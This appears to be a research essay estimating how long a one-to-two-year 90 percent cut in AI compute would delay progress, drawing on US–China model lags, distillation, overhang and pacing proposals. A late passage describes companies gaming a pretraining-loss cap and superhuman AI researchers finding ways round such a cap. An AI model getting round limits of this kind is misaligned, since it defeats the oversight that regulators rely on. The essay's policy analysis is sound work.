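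Most of these developers are Chinese companies, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Most also publish their models' weights, so comparisons of Chinese and American models cover many of the same models as comparisons of open-weight and closed ones.

### The gap in compute

The best-known figures compare national totals. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, at roughly seven to one. But companies train models, and each has only part of its country's chips. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

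Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers, and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, and 8,000 older chips. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

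That is about 7 percent of their figure for Colossus 2, or 5 percent of the 1.5 million H100-equivalents given earlier. In August 2024, the world's largest data centre had about as much capacity as Horinger has now, so China's largest sites are roughly two years behind. The gap will probably widen, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million.

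Chinese models are far less than two years behind, partly because the size of a country's data centres doesn't determine the size of its training runs. If the chips at the Horinger site ran as efficiently as the ones that trained GPT-4, they could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. That is more than 30 times the training compute of Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026.

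Compute estimates for individual models allow the best comparison, but few exist. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. It gives no estimate for Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.5, which came out that April.

### The gap in capability

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the leading model in at least 5 percent of resampled sets of benchmark scores. When Epoch AI simply required a higher score, the lag was six months, which is the fairer figure to compare with a formula about equal capability.

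The average difference on any one day was eight ECI points, with an interval of 7 to 11. At nine points per OOM, eight points correspond to an eightfold difference in effective compute.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found shorter lags. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. But a model's lag is shortest on the day of its release. By December 3, with no better open-weight model available, the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI's daily average includes this growth between releases.

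Both measures probably make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. It also notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, so a follower may be further behind than outsiders can measure.

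### Prediction and observation

The table converts each compute gap to years by dividing it by 1.8 and by 1.3 OOMs a year. The first three rows compare particular models. The fourth pairs Parrack's company-level compute ratio with the lag Epoch AI reports for open-weight models, and the last pairs Wang's national ratio with his estimate that American companies lead by six to nine months.

| Comparison | Compute ratio | OOMs | Predicted lag, months | Observed lag, months |
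|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 | 11 | 1.06 | 7–10 | about 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 0.92 | 6–8 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 | 86 | 1.94 | 13–18 | 7 |
| One Chinese and one leading US company | 3.5 | 0.54 | 4–5 | 4–6 |
| China and the United States | 7 | 0.85 | 6–8 | 6–9 |

Kimi K2.5 came out 5.7 months after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points lower. At the current trend of 16.6 points a year, that difference adds 1.3 months, for a total lag of seven months. This is the most useful comparison in the table, and the result is at the bottom of the predicted range. However, the 90 percent interval for Kimi K2.5's score runs from 145 to 155, a span equal to about seven months of progress.

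In the other model comparisons, the lag and the compute ratio depend heavily on which model is treated as the leader. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months, but OpenAI's o1 had reached about that level in December 2024, which makes the lag more than five months. Grok 4 used far more compute than GPT-5 and scored lower, so a ratio based on Grok 4 exaggerates how much compute a follower needed to match it.

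The formula predicts lags of the right order of magnitude, but the data can't test it more precisely. A six-month lag could mean that a tenfold compute gap causes slightly less delay than predicted, or that the real gap is about fourfold and causes slightly more.

### Help that followers get from leaders

Developers behind the frontier learn from the leaders' models and published methods. After a worldwide cut, nobody could do this once developers had regained the old frontier. The American government says that Moonshot relied heavily on distillation. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. He said it switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection, and that it had used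 Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips in Thailand, probably for training. If it did train on those chips, Moonshot's compute gap was smaller than outsiders assumed, which would also help explain why K3 was only three months behind. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts think this only partly explains how Chinese labs are catching up. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, treats distillation and gaps in the chip controls as separate problems that policymakers must address to preserve America's lead.

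A delay at the Chinese company Z.AI is better evidence that distillation matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter partly attributed this to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

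By a rough estimate, all this help shortens followers' lag from nine months to just under seven when they have a tenfold gap in compute. This assumes their efficiency grows at the catch-up rate of 1.2 OOMs a year, the median estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), rather than at the leaders' central rate of 0.7.

A follower that had to discover every method itself would be much further behind, because it would also have fewer chips for research. If research speed varies with the square root of research compute, a steady tenfold gap in all compute eventually leaves the follower 1.5 OOMs behind in effective training compute, or 10 to 14 months at the same two rates. Six months is much shorter, so followers probably get a large part of their progress from methods others discovered, unless their compute gap is much smaller than tenfold.

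Chinese models have also improved quickly without much larger training runs. From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to Kimi K2.5 thirteen months later, training compute rose only 1.8-fold, while the ECI score rose by 15 points. Extra compute explains about two of those points. Reasoning training, which added 6.6 points to DeepSeek's model, explains another large part. The remaining six or so points come from better methods and data, including any gains from distillation, and are equivalent to increasing training compute by about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year.

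This rate of 0.65 OOM a year is higher than the 0.5 suggested earlier for developers without larger runs, and about five times the 0.12 suggested for a cut in all chips. It is not a reliable estimate of what restricted leaders could sustain, because the Chinese companies had stronger models to learn from and may have had a growing supply of chips for research, even though their final runs hardly grew.

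### Handicaps that have nothing to do with chips

Followers may also lag for reasons that a compute cut would not reproduce. Wang points out that American companies earn far more revenue and use it to hire many of the world's best AI engineers, including researchers from China. A leading company that lost nine tenths of its chips would keep its staff, its private data and its records of past experiments, so it might do better with a tenth of the compute than a Chinese company does now.

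Amazon's open-weight model Ergo suggests that such differences can be large. Amazon is among the world's biggest spenders on data centres, yet Raschka found that Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when Amazon released its weights on December 1, almost three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release. The comparison shows that access to chips alone doesn't bring a company close to the frontier, but it doesn't prove that talent or data made the difference, because Amazon may have used only a little of its compute on Ergo.

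Developers with less money also have fewer chips for experiments, and a cut in compute would create the same handicap. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute lets a leading American company do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart with equally capable models, which is about the square root of 3.5.

### What Moonshot expects from a sudden loss

A company that has always had few chips can plan around the shortage, but one that suddenly loses most of its chips has to abandon work already under way. The closest thing to evidence on a sudden loss is an internal forecast at the Chinese developer Moonshot. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required licences when overseas data centres supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects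 the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing.

If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its former pace and fall another six months behind for every year without those chips. A two-year restriction would add a year to its lag.

The report doesn't give the share of Moonshot's compute that is overseas, so we can't convert this into a delay per order of magnitude. If research speed sets the time between releases and varies with the square root of compute, losing three quarters of the chips would double that time. If most of the time goes on a final run that takes longer on fewer chips, losing half would double it. Chips made in China could replace only some of the loss, since Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much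 total computing power as Nvidia.

The expectation also comes from unnamed people, who were making a forecast about a rule that had been in force for a week. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its next major model would be due around January 2027 on its usual schedule. If the company loses its overseas chips and that model arrives in July 2027 or later, the forecast will look right.

Z.AI's response shows how a company might limit the damage. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion weights. The new rules could still delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' source.

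### A lower bound

The observed lag is better read as a lower bound on the lag from a worldwide tenfold cut, provided that compute then grows at its old rate from the lower level. Followers shorten the observed lag by distilling leaders' models and copying their methods, public benchmarks make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, and the compute gap between individual companies may be well below tenfold. The main counterargument is that leading companies also have better staff and more money, which could explain part of the lag, but after a worldwide cut those advantages would not make up for the lack of a stronger model to learn from.

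At the pace of early 2026, a tenfold cut in compute seems to mean a delay of at least about six months. If progress has since doubled in speed, the same evidence supports a minimum of about three months. Raschka's lags of two to three months in late 2026 may reflect such a speed-up, but they could equally reflect a smaller gap in chips. We can't tell which without compute estimates for the newest Kimi models.

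## How long a delay would a one-to-two-year cut of 90 percent produce?

The basic formula assumes that compute drops once to a tenth of its level and immediately starts growing again. Under Buterin's proposal, compute would stay down for a year or two and then recover. Developers would fall further behind during the cut than the formula predicts, but they could partly catch up afterwards.

### A single step down

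The table gives the lag in months after a single tenfold cut, for different rates of growth in training compute and in efficiency.

| Efficiency growth per year | Compute grows 2.5 times a year | Compute grows 4.4 times a year | Compute grows 6.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 17 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 times | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| 5 times | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 times | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 50 times | 6 | 5 | 5 |

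The middle column uses Epoch AI's fit of compute growth for notable models since early 2022, and the efficiency rates span the 80 percent interval around its best guess. Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency, which changes the lag in the middle column from five to 13 months. Changing the rate of compute growth moves the lag by six months at most, and by only one month if efficiency improves fiftyfold a year.

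A lag in months also corresponds to a difference in time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about sevenfold in ten months, so a developer ten months behind would have a model with a time horizon of about three hours instead of 20.

The factor of seven is higher than the earlier estimates of 2.8 to 5 for a tenfold difference in compute because it combines a lag from older data with the latest pace of progress. If time horizons are growing faster because effective compute is growing faster, developers also make up the missing order of magnitude (OOM) sooner. If each OOM multiplies time horizons by 2.8, they would need only five and a half months. A factor of seven is right only if an OOM now increases time horizons much more than it did in older models.

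### Holding compute at a tenth

Now suppose regulators hold training compute at a tenth of its old level for the whole restriction. New models can then improve only through better methods, and the effective compute of the largest new run is

log₁₀ E(t) = log₁₀ E(0) − 1 + a × t

New runs match the old frontier after 1/a years, when efficiency gains have offset the tenfold cut. That takes 2.1 years if efficiency grows threefold a year, and one year if it grows tenfold. Until then, the best model is still one that developers trained before the cut. Without the cut, they would have surpassed it immediately, so the lag equals the time since the cut began.

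The lag grows more slowly once new runs pass the old frontier. After t years they are a × t − 1 OOMs beyond it. Unrestricted developers would have covered that distance in (a × t − 1)/(c + a) years, so

lag = t − (a × t − 1) / (c + a)

The next table assumes that, without the cut, compute would have grown fivefold a year (c = 0.70).

| Efficiency growth per year during the cut | Years to regain the old frontier | Lag after one year, months | Lag after two years, months |
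|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 times | 1.4 | 12 | 21 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 12 | 17 |
| 50 times | 0.6 | 9 | 12 |

These rates are plausible if the restriction covers only final training runs. A restriction on all chips would also slow research. If research ran at a third of its usual speed, developers whose methods normally improve tenfold a year would need three years instead of one to regain the old frontier. So with a restriction on all chips, the lag when the restriction ends is probably about as long as the restriction itself.

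### What lasts after the chips come back

The lasting delay is the lag that remains after compute has recovered. It can be much shorter than the lag at the end of the restriction, depending on what happened to research and to the supply of chips. For a two-year cut, with c at 0.70 and a at 0.48, the steps are as follows:

1. Without a cut, compute would have grown by 2 × 0.70 = 1.40 OOMs and efficiency by 2 × 0.48 = 0.96, a total of 2.36.
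2. Suppose research continues at full speed and compute jumps back to its old trend when the restriction ends. Developers then have the full 2.36 OOMs, and no delay lasts.
3. Suppose research runs at a third of its usual speed instead. Efficiency rises by only 0.32 OOM, which is 0.64 too little. At the normal 1.18 OOMs a year, making that up takes 0.64/1.18 = 0.54 years, so about half a year lasts.
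4. Suppose compute also returns only to its level before the cut, and grows from there. Developers are then missing a further 1.40 OOMs, or 2.04 in total, and 2.04/1.18 = 1.7 years last.

The lasting delay is proportional to the length of the cut. After a one-year cut, it would be zero, three months or ten months in the same three cases.

The depth of the cut matters less than its length, because chips that are switched back on leave no gap in compute, however many were off. Depth affects the lasting delay only by slowing research. If each tenfold loss of chips slows research threefold, a 99 percent cut slows it ninefold. When compute returns to trend, deepening a two-year cut from 90 to 99 percent raises the lasting delay from six and a half months to just under nine. Keeping the 90 percent cut in place for a third year would add more than that.

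The delay also depends on when a capability would otherwise have arrived. The next table shows the delay in months for a two-year cut.

| When the capability would have arrived, months after the cut | Research unaffected, compute back on trend | Research at a third of its speed, compute back on trend | Research at a third of its speed, compute back at its old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
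| 6 | 18 | 18 | 21 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| 18 | 6 | 6.5 | 21 |
| 24 | 0 | 6.5 | 21 |
| 36 | 0 | 6.5 | 21 |

A temporary cut delays imminent capabilities much more than distant ones. Even with a complete recovery, a capability that was a month away arrives almost two years late, while one that was three years away arrives on time.

Progress in 2027 may depend more on better methods than these rates assume. At seven months per OOM, effective compute grows by about 1.7 OOMs a year. If growth in physical compute accounts for 0.6 OOMs of that, more efficient methods account for the other 1.1. If a two-year cut then slowed research fourfold, the middle of the range suggested earlier, the lasting delay would be about a year even if physical compute returned to trend. If physical compute returned only to its level before the cut, the delay would again be 1.7 years.

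A delay that comes only from slower research may shrink after the restriction ends, because developers who have found fewer ideas still have easier ones left to find. Once research compute is back on trend, efficiency climbs towards its old path, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this kind of adjustment has a half-life of months. In the simplest version of Jones's equation for research, a shortfall of 0.64 OOM shrinks to about 0.13 within a year, equivalent to a delay of little more than a month.

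The longer delay is more durable. If compute returns only to its old level, research compute stays behind too, and easy ideas can't fully make up for it. With a weight of 0.5 on chips in research, efficiency ends up about 0.70 orders of magnitude behind its old path, and the lasting delay is 1.8 years. The chip supply after the restriction therefore matters more than how much research slowed during it.

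### What the model leaves out

Developers could keep training their best existing model instead of starting each new one from scratch. Suppose they do six four-month runs over two years, each with a tenth of the physical compute that went into the original model. If methods improve threefold a year, each run adds more than the one before, and together they raise the model's effective compute 2.8-fold, or by 0.45 OOM. The lag at the end would be about 19 months instead of 24, or about 21 months if research slowed to a third of its speed. This estimate assumes that the effective compute from each run adds up, although some new methods would work only in a model trained from scratch.

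The model also leaves out the chips needed to run AI systems. With a tenth of the chips, a company can run only about a tenth as many copies of a given system. The best system might be two years behind while the total work that AI does falls by much more than a two-year delay would suggest.

Developers still need time to train a new model after the chips come back, but the equations omit that time. If the first large run takes three or four months, the lag after a two-year cut grows to about 27 or 28 months before it starts to fall.

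That first run might also go badly. If compute returned to trend after two years, developers could attempt a run 25 times as large as any they had done before. AI Impacts points out that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though it doesn't estimate how much better. Developers would probably do an intermediate run first, which would delay a full recovery by several more months.

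### Overhang

An overhang exists when developers could quickly make their systems much more capable if the rules allowed it. AI Impacts suggests measuring it in OOMs of training compute. Suppose companies kept buying chips at the old rate throughout a two-year cut. On the day the restriction ended, their compute would be 25 times its original level and 250 times what they had used the day before. That 250-fold increase is an overhang of 2.4 OOMs, on top of any methods they had discovered but lacked the compute to use.

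They probably would not keep buying chips, since few companies would pay for hardware that might sit idle for two years, especially with less revenue from customers. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published in December 2023, reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused progress and rapid growth then returned it to the old trend, and found no good example.

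The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend after a pause without a technical cause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose very fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend, and then progress paused again. Optical cables did return to their trend, but their pause had a technical cause. The next generation needed three design changes at once, while most earlier ones had needed one.

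The post gives several reasons why catching up may be uncommon. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors and skilled staff leave a field that looks blocked. AI is also one of the main markets for graphics chips, so restricting AI would slow progress in chips too. Record-breaking cars, by contrast, were never an important market for jet engines. The post concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than jump back to trend.

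A more recent case, from AI, suggests the opposite. If gw is right about how OpenAI recovered from its pretraining stall, developers can quickly turn spare chips into better models. But that stall had a technical cause, as the pause in optical cables did, and OpenAI kept buying chips because it had other uses for them, whereas Buterin's switch would have left nine tenths of them with no use.

An outcome between these two therefore seems most likely for compute. If companies eventually recovered half of the compute growth they missed, a two-year cut that slowed research to a third of its speed would cause a lasting delay of about 1.1 years. Recovery would also take time, because companies that had stopped ordering chips would have to wait for new ones even after turning their old ones back on. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes very roughly half a year.

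An overhang could do more harm if AI systems were doing most AI research when the restriction ended. Forethought makes this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The deal would pause progress in methods from about 2030 while both countries kept building chips, and total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033. At the AI Futures Project's figure of a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033.

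By the same estimate, if chip purchases continued during a two-year cut, an explosion would have 25 times the compute and run about nine and a half times as fast as it would have on the chips available before the cut. A year of progress would take less than six weeks. Forethought prefers to stop building chips and chip factories and let capabilities advance slowly through better methods. That would remove most of the compute overhang and make the longer-lasting delay more likely, because there would be no stock of new chips to switch on.

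### Comparing ways to slow AI down

Under other restrictions, different things accumulate. In late 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, examines a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) The paper compares this with moving compute away from capabilities research and with deployment lags, waiting periods like the one Amodei proposed.

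They argue that almost any method of slowing AI creates an overhang. The table shows what builds up under each of the three and under Buterin's cut.

| Restriction | What builds up | What companies can do when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on pretraining loss | Better training methods that nobody has used in a large run | Train a new base model, which takes months |
| Moving compute away from capabilities research | Chips busy with customers and safety work | Move the chips back to research |
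| Deployment lag | Better models that are not yet doing AI research | Put those models to work at once |
| 90 percent cut in all chips | Idle chips and untested ideas | Switch the chips on, then experiment and train |

A deployment lag probably allows the fastest catch-up, since the better models already exist. Somebody could also leak or steal the methods that build up under a loss cap, and a rival outside the agreement could then use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues would support a loss cap much more strongly if it also limited progress in pretraining methods.

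A loss cap would also restrict companies less than a 90 percent cut in compute would, because they could keep improving models through reinforcement learning, one of the problems Kaplan raised for Anthropic. According to Lorica, the company thinks a cap would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and would give them time to find better training methods. Ivanov calculates that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress if the trend in open-weight models also holds for leading companies, which he considers far from certain. At half speed, a two-year cap would leave the frontier about one year behind, compared with about two years for a cut in all chips.

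Companies could also get around the cap. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its measured perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler versions would be harder to catch. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that further training could turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then find ways to build more capable systems despite the cap.

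Moving compute to other uses can come closer to a tenfold cut. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring companies to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety work whose code and results they would have to publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for everything else, a cut of about 13 times from the 64 percent that capabilities research takes in Larsen and Dean's illustrative budget. Unlike Buterin's switch, this rule would keep the chips running and earning money, so companies would still have a strong reason to buy more. Compute for research would be more likely to return to trend when the rule ended, and less of the delay would last.

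Larsen and colleagues think a delay still has value even if it creates an overhang. The delay is harmful on balance only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time was worth. For this reason they still favour a loss cap, despite its gaps. The same reasoning applies to Buterin's cut, since a year of preparation isn't lost when AI catches up.

How much that year is worth depends on when it comes. AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable just before AI becomes very dangerous, when safety researchers have more capable models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. If a restriction ended suddenly, developers could pass through that period in a few months. If the recovery were complete, two years' worth of new capabilities would arrive almost together, as soon as the first large training runs finished.

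Larsen and colleagues note that capabilities would not catch up within months if the limits lasted, or if regulators lifted them gradually. Suppose regulators let compute climb from a tenth of its old level back to its old trend over the two years after a two-year cut. Compute would have to grow by 1.9 OOMs a year. With efficiency growing at its usual 0.48 OOMs a year, total progress would be about 2.4 OOMs a year, twice the normal pace. Capabilities would still catch up, but over two years instead of a few months, and regulators could stop the increase if a new model proved dangerous.
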